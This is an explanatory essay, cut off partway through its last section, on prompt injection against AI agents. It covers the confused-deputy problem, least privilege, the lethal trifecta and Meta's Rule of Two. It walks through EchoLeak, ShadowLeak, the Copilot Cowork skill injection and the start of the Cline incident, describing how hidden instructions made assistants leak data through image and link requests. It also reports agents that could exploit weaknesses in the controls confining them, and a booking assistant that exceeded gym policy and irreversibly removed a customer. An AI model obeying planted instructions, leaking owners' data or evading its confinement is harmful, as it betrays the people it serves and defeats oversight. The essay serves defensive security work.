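# Treating an AI agent's permissions as permissions granted to an attacker

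## Why an agent's permissions are counted as the attacker's

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, with little or no human direction of each step. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, given everything written so far. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model's output requests it, such as reading a mailbox, running a shell command or making a payment. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes such agents as systems that interpret instructions in ordinary language, make plans and act through external tools. An agent's permissions are the actions that the surrounding software will carry out at the agent's request. A chatbot without permissions can at worst produce bad text, while an agent with permission to send mail can send that text to people.

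Much of what an agent reads, such as e-mails, web pages, shared documents and code comments, comes from people other than its owner. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The attacker does not need access to the agent and can simply leave the text where the agent will later read it.

Many security engineers plan as if every permission an agent holds also belonged to anyone who can write something it reads. This worst-case assumption is a planning rule, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed. An owner who follows it gives the agent fewer permissions and so gets less work out of it.

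### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases have a similar problem, and engineers found a fix for it. Most databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types fragments of SQL instead can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. This attack is called SQL injection, and the fix is the parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then fills the slot. Because the structure is already set, the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value and cannot read it as a command.

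A language model has no separate slot for data. The developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and a stranger's e-mail all reach it as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and it processes them all the same way, by predicting the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that asks for approval. Because that line is in the same sequence as the recruiter's instruction, the model may act on it.

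Developers' partial defenses include training models to prioritize the developer's and the owner's words, putting markers around outside text, and running detectors that look for injections. David C objects that all of these impose a distinction between instructions and other text that the underlying technology lacks. Lists of forbidden phrases are the least effective, since an attacker can reword a request without limit. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* similarly concludes that an instruction to a model works more like a suggestion, and that nothing in the architecture separates it from other text.

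This argument rests on the design of current models, and David C hedges it by saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. If he is right, an owner cannot rule out a successful injection. One cannot tell from the architecture alone how often injections succeed.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Long before language models, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

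Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so the compiler wrote those to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the operators gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

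The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler tried to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them.

Every component had done what its programmers intended. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX either, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Refusing the billing file by name would protect only one of several sensitive files, and programmers would have to extend the list whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until the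 operators added the license.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare first patched this with a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

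Hardy prefers to fix this with capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would pass in another for the debugging output. A user with no authority over the billing file would have no capability for it to pass, and could not make the compiler write to it just by giving its name.

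Capabilities work for a compiler because separate pieces of code write the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer can tie each piece to the right capability once, whatever the user types. In an agent, a model chooses the tool and its arguments in a single process of prediction over all the text. An engineer can give a mail assistant separate capabilities for separate jobs, but the model's output selects among them, and the stranger's words help shape that output. Capabilities still limit what the agent can touch, but they cannot ensure that it uses each one on behalf of the person who supplied it. David C likewise writes that engineers can mitigate a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". Some researchers try to reduce the model's control over the choice, as CaMeL does by tracking where data came from.

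### What the security agencies advise

If an owner cannot prevent the confusion, they can only limit the damage. David C writes that when a system calls tools based on a model's output, prompt injection can do as much damage as "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs". (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) He advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code outside the model that blocks certain actions whatever the model produces. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he suggests that the system may be a poor use for a language model.

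His post also quotes a stricter rule, from an exchange on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison. While a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. David C illustrates this with e-mail. Nobody would give privileged tools to a random outsider, so a model reading mail from random outsiders should not have them either. NCC Group similarly argues that the functions available to a model should change with the data it receives. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

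National agencies adopted the same reasoning in 2026, mostly in a milder form. The fullest statement is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits the agent's privileges and can then modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is taken under the agent's identity. The agencies call this a confused deputy. The guidance does not include a count of real cases.

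The guidance's main remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. It gives two examples of agents with too much access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox. It says organisations should never grant agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the French and German agencies likewise recommend limiting access rights and having humans supervise critical decisions.

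The NCSC followed with interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency warns against relying solely on the safeguards built into a model. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that it counts the credentials available to an agent, including access keys and logged-in sessions, as part of the agent's potential blast radius, the most damage that a hijacked or mistaken agent could do. An owner therefore has to list an agent's credentials as well as its tools, because an agent with a shell command and a stored key can get into whatever the key opens.

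### The assumption stated

Let P be any party who can write something that agent A will read. P's authority is the set of things P can do unaided. The reach of A is everything obtainable by using A's permissions, including further access gained through them. The worst-case assumption is then:

authority of P, for planning purposes = P's own authority ∪ reach of A

The sign ∪ means that P has everything in either set. The rule applies to each such party separately, and there may be many. P can be anyone who knows a mail assistant's address, or anyone who can publish a page that a web-browsing agent might open. The rule depends on who could have written the text, regardless of who delivered it, so a message that a trusted colleague forwards still counts as the original writer's.

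If agent A can write to something that agent B reads, A's reach also includes B's. In the purchasing scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, for example, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs and trust its actions.

The rule from Bista and Willison fits the same notation. While P's text is in the input:

permissions A may use = A's permissions ∩ P's own authority

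The intersection (∩) contains only what is in both sets. P gains no new authority, because P could already do everything the agent is still allowed to do. If the input contains text from several parties, the agent may do only what every one of those parties could already do.

Read literally, though, the formula restricts only the agent's actions and doesn't cover the information it already has. Suppose an agent has read its owner's private files and then opens a stranger's web page. The agent may still contact public websites, because any stranger may do so, and its requests can carry private data to an outside server. The rule therefore also has to cover what the agent has already read, by keeping text that P may not see out of any input that contains text P wrote.

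Another way to set out the assumption is to split the expected loss into three factors:

expected loss = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt steers the agent × damage within reach

The worst-case assumption sets both the chance that someone attacks and the chance that the attack works to 1. Suppose, using invented figures for one year, that the chance of an attack is 50%, the chance that it works is 2%, and the agent's permissions allow £50,000 of damage. The expected loss is £500, but under the worst-case assumption the owner plans for £50,000, a hundred times as much.

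Planning on the larger figure makes sense because attackers influence the first two factors. They are more likely to try when the agent can reach something more valuable, and they can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give about an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, which helps defenders because failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. The damage within reach is the factor an owner can set without predicting anyone's behaviour, and least privilege reduces it by removing permissions.

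There is a reasonable case against counting an agent's permissions as the attacker's. If both chances are low and stay low under repeated attempts, the owner gives up useful work to avoid a loss that would seldom happen. The assumption also makes no distinction between a model that resists most injections and one that resists hardly any, if the two have the same permissions. Whether the chances are low enough to rely on has to be measured.

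### A mail assistant

In an invented example, an assistant has permission to read any message in its owner's mailbox, send messages in her name and delete messages. Each morning she asks it to summarise her new mail. A stranger who knows her address can send her a message, but on his own he can do nothing else to the mailbox. The table lists what he gains under each version of the rule.

| Permission | Direct access to the tools | The whole reach | Privileges drop to the stranger's |
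|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Every message in the mailbox | Also her accounts elsewhere, where a message in the mailbox is enough to reset the password | Nothing: the assistant can open only his own message |
| Send | Messages in her name | Also whatever colleagues, or their agents, do because they trust those messages | Nothing: the assistant cannot send as her |
| Delete | The loss of any message | Also concealment, if warnings disappear before she sees them | Nothing: the assistant cannot delete |

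The second column follows the NCSC's wording, which overstates what an attacker gains from permission to read. A person who held the tools directly would see what they return, but when a stranger works through an e-mail, the results go back to the model. The permission to send gives him a way to get them out. Without it, and provided that displaying the summary does not itself contact an outside server, he can distort the summary but cannot learn what is in the mailbox. An owner therefore has to assess permissions in combination. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, note that in the case called EchoLeak, one e-mail made Microsoft's Copilot pass files to an outsider.

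According to the same slides, recovery tools can restore files but cannot undo a disclosure. If the mail provider keeps backups, deletion may be the least harmful of the three permissions to lose control of, because the user could recover deleted mail but could not take back private mail that had reached a stranger.

Least privilege is easy to apply to the morning summary, which needs only permission to read new mail. The owner can withdraw the other two permissions without losing anything she was using. The stranger can then only mislead her about her mail, which is usually a nuisance but occasionally worse.

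Now suppose the owner wants the assistant to answer routine enquiries from customers. To do this, it must read text written by strangers and send replies. Least privilege allows both because the task requires them, but the rule from Bista and Willison forbids sending because strangers wrote the text. Splitting the job between one agent that reads and another that sends does not help by itself, because the stranger's text still influences the second agent through the first agent's summary. The owner could approve each reply before it goes out, but she would lose much of the time she hoped to save.

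### Harm without an outside attacker, and borrowed skill

Counting an agent's permissions as the attacker's helps protect the agent's owner from outsiders, so it helps little when the owner is the attacker and grants the permissions on purpose. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous intrusions in the United States in which attackers ran their own agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. Victims can't restrict the permissions of an attacker's agent, but least privilege on their own accounts still helps, and CISA recommends it.

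The assumption that an attacker holds the agent's permissions covers a disloyal employee who has less authority than the agent. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives a hypothetical example in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the request comes from outside the privileged IT group.

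The assumption does not cover a model that makes a mistake without an attacker's influence. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an assistant that a user in Australia had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. No attacker had written to the assistant, so there was no P for the assumption to start from. The third factor in the loss still applied, because the booking system carried out the assistant's requests regardless of the gym's policy. Withdrawing permissions guards against such mistakes, but screening the text that an agent reads does not.

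Assuming that an attacker has "direct access" may understate the risk, because an attacker who steers an agent can also use the model's skill. The model can go through thousands of messages quickly, pick out the valuable ones and write convincingly in the owner's style. What the permissions make possible therefore depends partly on who is using them, and a barrier that would stop the attacker alone may not stop the model. Turner reports that the NCSC's August advice warns that agents could discover and exploit weaknesses in the controls that confine them.

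It is hard to say how much a hijacked agent's skill adds to what its permissions already give an attacker. CISA found that agents let attackers work faster and at larger scale, but with the same techniques and against the same vulnerabilities. Those agents worked for the attackers from the start, so the finding applies to hijacked agents only by analogy. Still, it suggests that an owner should assume the agent can reach a poorly defended neighbouring system, even if its listed permissions don't include that system.

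## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the rules that withhold one permission of three

An AI assistant that cannot send mail can still leak what it reads if displaying its answers triggers a request to an outside server. This could happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant for Microsoft's office software. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that one e-mail from a stranger could make Copilot pass a company's confidential data to an outsider. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to the paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

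### One e-mail and no click

Copilot answers a question by first searching the company's own material. According to the finders' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), it searches the employee's mailbox, cloud storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Copilot adds the passages it finds to the model's input, next to the question. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can put text in the mailbox it searches by sending the employee an e-mail.

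The attack began with such an e-mail, which could come from any address. The researchers had written it to seem relevant to many subjects, and it sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about one of them. Copilot then put the e-mail into the model's input along with internal documents. The model followed the e-mail's instructions to pick out sensitive details from the rest of its input and write them into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images without waiting for a click, so the employee's browser requested that address and sent the details to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral write that this looked like a broken image to the employee.

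Aim Labs calls this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the e-mail or follow a link. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question, but an ordinary one was enough. According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in the model's input, including earlier messages in the chat and any documents Copilot had retrieved. Other documents the employee could open would not leak unless they entered the input. But the e-mail would have stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again for any later question that matched it.

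The researchers bypassed Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter on links and its restriction on which sites the page could load images from.

Copilot could not send e-mail on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so a list of its tools would have made it look like an assistant that could only read. But the window that displayed its answers could let data out by loading images, so loading an image was in effect one of Copilot's permissions. An owner who wants to know what an agent can do therefore has to check what happens to its output as well as its tools. Ravia's comparison with older software is in effect the confused deputy problem.

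Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records describe an attack that needs no privileges and no action by the user. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now strips certain links and images from outside content and reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts.

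Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, and it confirmed to Aim Labs that no customers were affected. EchoLeak is evidence of what an outsider could reach, but not of how often outsiders try. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting or caution by users would have prevented the attack.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that attack too, an e-mail made Copilot retrieve private mail, but the data left only if the user clicked a link. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote on the day of disclosure that EchoLeak extended an attack already seen in a dozen products.

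A related flaw in ChatGPT, called ShadowLeak, became public the same month. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which reads many sources to write a report, could connect to a user's Gmail account. A crafted e-mail could make it find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside website. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that OpenAI's servers sent the data, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there was again no evidence of a campaign against the public.

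Reddy and Gujral assessed which defences would have stopped EchoLeak. They ran no experiments and did not reproduce the attack, so their findings assume that each defence works as intended. They found that separating outside text from inside text in the model's input would make the injection less likely to work but would not stop the final leak, whereas strict limits on what the page may load would stop it. They also suggest that Copilot never use mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. This would block EchoLeak by design, but Copilot would sometimes leave out relevant information that an outsider had sent.

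### Messages to oneself

In May 2026 the security company PromptArmor reported the same kind of channel in Copilot Cowork, a newer Microsoft product that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. According to its report, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Cowork works with the user's own Microsoft permissions and can read nearly everything the user can. Microsoft's documentation stated that Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an e-mail, but PromptArmor found that it sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user. Users had no setting to change this.

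A message to oneself, which the exception allowed, could contain images hosted on outside websites. When the user opened the message in Teams or Outlook, the program requested those images, and the requests carried data out as they had in EchoLeak. A designer might understandably allow the exception, since a message to oneself seems to go nowhere.

In the demonstration, the user had uploaded a skill, a file of instructions that prepares an agent for a particular kind of job. Someone else had written the file, and five of its 81 lines were an injection. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork gathered download links for the user's recent files and hid them in a message to the user. Anyone with such a link could download the file without logging in. A web address can hold only a limited amount of text, but a download link fits in that space and can give access to a whole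 document, such as a spreadsheet.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The company first let Cowork choose between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then repeated the test with Opus 4.7, the more advanced model. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. This is limited but direct evidence that an attacker who hijacks an agent gains the use of its skill as well as its permissions. Five trials of one scenario that the testers designed cannot show how often an attack would succeed against other users.

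A stranger may have written the skill a user uploads, even if the user thinks of it as part of the software. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, which planted hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, a site where users of the agent OpenClaw find add-ons. The skills looked like tools for trading, cryptocurrency wallets and office work, but could steal passwords and documents. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* lists other ways for attackers to reach Cowork, including incoming e-mail and Teams messages from guests. Users can also schedule a task such as the weekly review to run repeatedly, with nobody present to stop it.

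PromptArmor presented its findings as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, though it had separately reported a bug that let data leave Cowork's isolated working environment directly. Its main advice is to limit what each user can open, because Cowork can open the same things. Administrators can also block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, but people can then view those files only in a browser, not in programs such as Word and Excel. Discussing the case on 26 May, Willison (2026) emphasised the combination of messages sent to oneself without approval and images that load from elsewhere, neither of which looks dangerous alone.

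In 2026, Microsoft also published records of other flaws that could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot to disclose information, including *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Neither required customers to do anything.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after EchoLeak was disclosed, Willison named the combination behind such leaks. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists three characteristics of an agent's tools: access to the user's private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data". Exposure here means any mechanism through which text or images controlled by an attacker could reach the model. Willison writes that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker.

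Copilot had all three permissions, though the third, a way to send data out, was hard to spot. Willison's definition covers it because he counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible way out, whether it calls another program, loads an image or only offers the user a link to click. Even a search tool can be a way out. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how Abi Raghuram showed in September 2025 that a document with hidden text could make the agent in Notion, a note-taking service, leak a client list through its web search tool.

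An attacker needs all three parts of the trifecta to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Willison counts fourteen earlier leaks of this type between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. He considers that channel the easiest of the three to remove without making a product much less useful. The other two are harder to remove because private data is often the reason for having an assistant, and most interesting text comes from other people.

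However, a vendor can repair only its own product. Users increasingly connect tools from several suppliers to one agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so, and may assemble the trifecta without noticing. Sometimes a single tool has all three permissions. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offered an MCP tool that could read problem reports written by anyone, open private code and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

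Software can look for such combinations before an attack happens. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten combinations of abilities that are dangerous when an agent's skills are taken together, even if each skill is harmless by itself. Its version of the trifecta checks only for access to private data and for external communication. The paper leaves out exposure to untrusted content because that is how an attack arrives, and it cannot be determined from a skill's abilities. This is close to the worst-case assumption that hostile text will eventually reach the agent, which leaves only the other two conditions to control.

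### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

An agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage without sending data anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta to cover such harm. It also borrows from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the software on which Google's Chrome browser is built. Under that rule, which has been in Chromium's documentation since 2019 (Willison, 2025), programmers may choose at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, a programming language without built-in safety protections, and high privilege.

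Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of Meta's three properties within a session (one continuous run in which the model keeps earlier text in its input). The rule applies until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. The table lists the properties beside the parts of the trifecta.

| Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
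| Access to private data | [B] The agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data | [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally |

To change state is to alter something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. Counting each property as 1 if the agent has it and 0 if it does not, the rule for an agent working unsupervised is:

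A + B + C ≤ 2 in any one session

Each part of the trifecta falls under a different one of Meta's three properties, so an agent with the full trifecta always breaks the Rule of Two. An agent can also break the rule without the full trifecta, as the coding agent in the next table does. The table's three agents are invented, but the remedies follow Meta's examples.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | A remedy and its cost |
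|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant that reads the whole inbox and sends replies | All three parts | A, B and C | The owner approves each draft, which takes time |
| Web researcher in a browser with no logged-in accounts | Two parts: it has no private data | A and C | None needed, but it cannot use the owner's accounts or files |
| Coding agent that reads public bug reports and can alter live systems, but cannot contact anyone outside the company | Two parts: it has no outward channel | A, B and C | It reads only what known colleagues wrote, so someone else must handle the public reports |

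An attacker who hijacked the coding agent could not steal anything but could make it break the company's service. The trifecta doesn't cover this because Willison meant it to describe theft. The entry for the web researcher also needs a qualification, because whatever the owner types into the request is in the model's input and a hostile page could get it sent elsewhere. Meta therefore limits private information "beyond the initial prompt" and advises developers to tell users how the agent might share their data.

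Meta describes three ways for the mail assistant to comply. The developer can let it read only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, which removes A. The developer can run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes B but makes it useless for anyone's actual mail. Or the developer can restrict C by letting it send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

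The Microsoft cases show that a developer has to apply these rules carefully. Limiting senders to trusted friends does not help if a friend forwards a stranger's text. Restricting recipients would not have helped in Copilot Cowork, because the recipient was the user and the data left when the message was opened. A developer who wants to remove C has to account for every request that the agent's output can trigger, including later requests from other programs.

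### Harm with two of the three

Meta's original diagram labelled the combinations of two properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison praised the rule for including changes of state, but objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. He saw no neat fix, because an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

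Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not matter to its user's security, such as those in a closed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Suppose an agent reads comments from the public and posts on a company's social media account. It holds no secrets, but a stranger could make it publish something defamatory in the company's name. On Ayzenberg's reading, the account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. The reply answers the objection but weakens the idea that any two properties can be chosen. An agent that can change something important already has B and C, so only A can be withheld. For such agents, the rule means not letting them act unsupervised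 on text that outsiders could have written. Whoever applies it also has to decide in advance which systems are important, and a system that looks harmless may matter because of what other people do with it.

An attacker can do some harm through an agent that has no permission to act. In a post that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gives the example of an attacker who tries to bias an agent's opinion while it is shopping. If the agent only recommends a product and the user then buys it, the attacker has gained a sale without making the agent leak or change anything. Withholding permissions cannot prevent this, because the harm comes through the agent's answer, which the user wants.

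Meta acknowledges much of this. It says the rule does not address less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response, or protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. An agent with only B and C may still have far more of both than its task requires.

### Tasks that need all three

Many useful jobs require all three permissions. To answer a customer's question about an order, an agent has to read the customer's message, look up the order and send a reply. A travel assistant has to read websites, know the traveller's details and make a booking. Meta says that an agent needing all three in one session should not run autonomously. Instead, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should provide "another reliable means of validation". For the travel assistant, Meta proposes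 that the traveller confirm every reservation and payment, and that the assistant visit only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, not addresses it composes itself.

Approval works only if the person can see what they are approving. In Copilot Cowork, the images that carried the links were invisible in the message, and PromptArmor found that Cowork's record of its actions did not show the malicious content even when the user clicked on the entry. A user asked whether to send themselves a message might have said yes. Meta warns that users may confirm blindly, and people who must approve many actions tend to stop reading the requests.

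The alternative is to start a new session, which clears the model's input, including the stranger's text. The agent can then safely receive permissions that were unsafe while the text was there. However, the stranger may have influenced any summary the first session passes on. If the first session can pass on only one choice from a fixed list, such as "refund" or "late delivery", the stranger can cause a wrong choice but cannot send an instruction. The second session also learns much less about what the customer wanted.

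Meta also allows an agent's properties to change within a session, but only in one direction. An agent could begin with A and C, using the internet freely with no private data, and then lose the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems. An injection picked up on the internet would remain in its input and could still steer it, but the agent could not send the private data out. It must not regain the ability to communicate externally while the private data remains in its input, so this approach suits jobs that end in an internal report, but not the customer's enquiry, which ends in a reply.

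Meta concedes that the rule doesn't suit some sought-after uses well, such as background tasks where stopping for a person's approval would be disruptive or useless. It hopes that other AI systems will eventually give the approval in these cases.

Willison doubts that software trained to recognise attacks can be relied on so heavily. In his post criticising the rule, he also discussed *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated them all. Some of the defences were designed to stop attempts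 to make a chatbot break its own rules, so the figures do not directly measure the risk for mail assistants. The results still led Willison to call the Rule of Two, despite his objection, the best practical advice then available for building agents.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI lets users withhold one permission by switching on a setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations, including companies, schools and healthcare providers. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal and small business accounts. In Meta's terms, Lockdown Mode leaves ChatGPT with A and B and removes most of C.

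When ChatGPT opens a live web page, it sends the page's address to the server that hosts the page, and whoever runs the server can read anything hidden in the address. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can open only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls. Fixed rules in the software enforce this restriction, so a model that has followed a stranger's instructions cannot bypass it.

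OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what else it restricts:

- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it cannot fetch images from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, are unavailable.
- ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, though it can work on files that the user uploads.
- Users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, use the network.
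- On personal and small business accounts, ChatGPT loses live access to outside services and the ability to make changes in connected apps where these conflict with the setting's protections.

Restricting images would have closed the channel that EchoLeak used, and switching off deep research would have closed ShadowLeak's. Connected apps are harder to deal with. In organisation-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not turn off every app, and administrators choose which ones members may use. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that a malicious outsider would not see the result. Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user suggest that this is hard to confirm.

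Lockdown Mode does not stop injections from reaching ChatGPT. One in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The setting also does not change ChatGPT's memory, conversation sharing or the use of conversations for training. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak, and mentions enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

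When OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode, it said the setting was meant for a small group of highly security-conscious people, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. By June it was also recommending the setting for times when someone would give up some features for stricter protection. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful when the setting is on. A user can switch it off for a single chat, which reduces the inconvenience, but must then judge correctly each time whether that chat will combine private data with a stranger's text.

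Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it cuts off the outward channel without relying on an AI system that an attacker could subvert. He also inferred that if some users need this setting, ChatGPT without it does not robustly protect anyone against a sufficiently determined attacker. OpenAI's advice is consistent with that inference, because it depends on who is likely to attract such an attacker. People who assume the worst case would ignore that likelihood and decide based on what an attacker could take from their account. An unknown accountant with clients' tax records in ChatGPT would then have as good a reason to switch on Lockdown Mode as a well-known executive.

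The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers decide whether to let Codex use the internet, on a settings page where OpenAI labels the option "Elevated Risk".

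## Cline: from a public issue report to a tampered software release

Cline is an open-source coding tool that uses language models to write and edit programs. Programmers install it as an extension to an editor such as VS Code or run a separate command-line version. On 17 February 2026, an outsider published a tampered release of the command-line version. The publishing key they used had probably leaked through an AI agent that itself had no permission to publish anything. Cline's developers used the agent to sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can file.

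### From the report to the tampered release

Cline's maintainers added the agent on 21 December 2025 to give each new issue a first response. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), describes how it worked. Whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub's servers started Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and put the issue's title directly into the model's input. The agent could read and edit files, search the web and run shell commands.

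Khan privately told Cline about the danger on 1 January 2026. He tried three more times over the next five weeks but received only a ticket number, so he published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after his first report. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, according to the company's post-mortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem* (2026) reproduces at length.

Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens, the secret keys that let a program release software in Cline's name. On 11 February it told Khan that it had replaced them all, but its staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. The exposed token still worked. Staff had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

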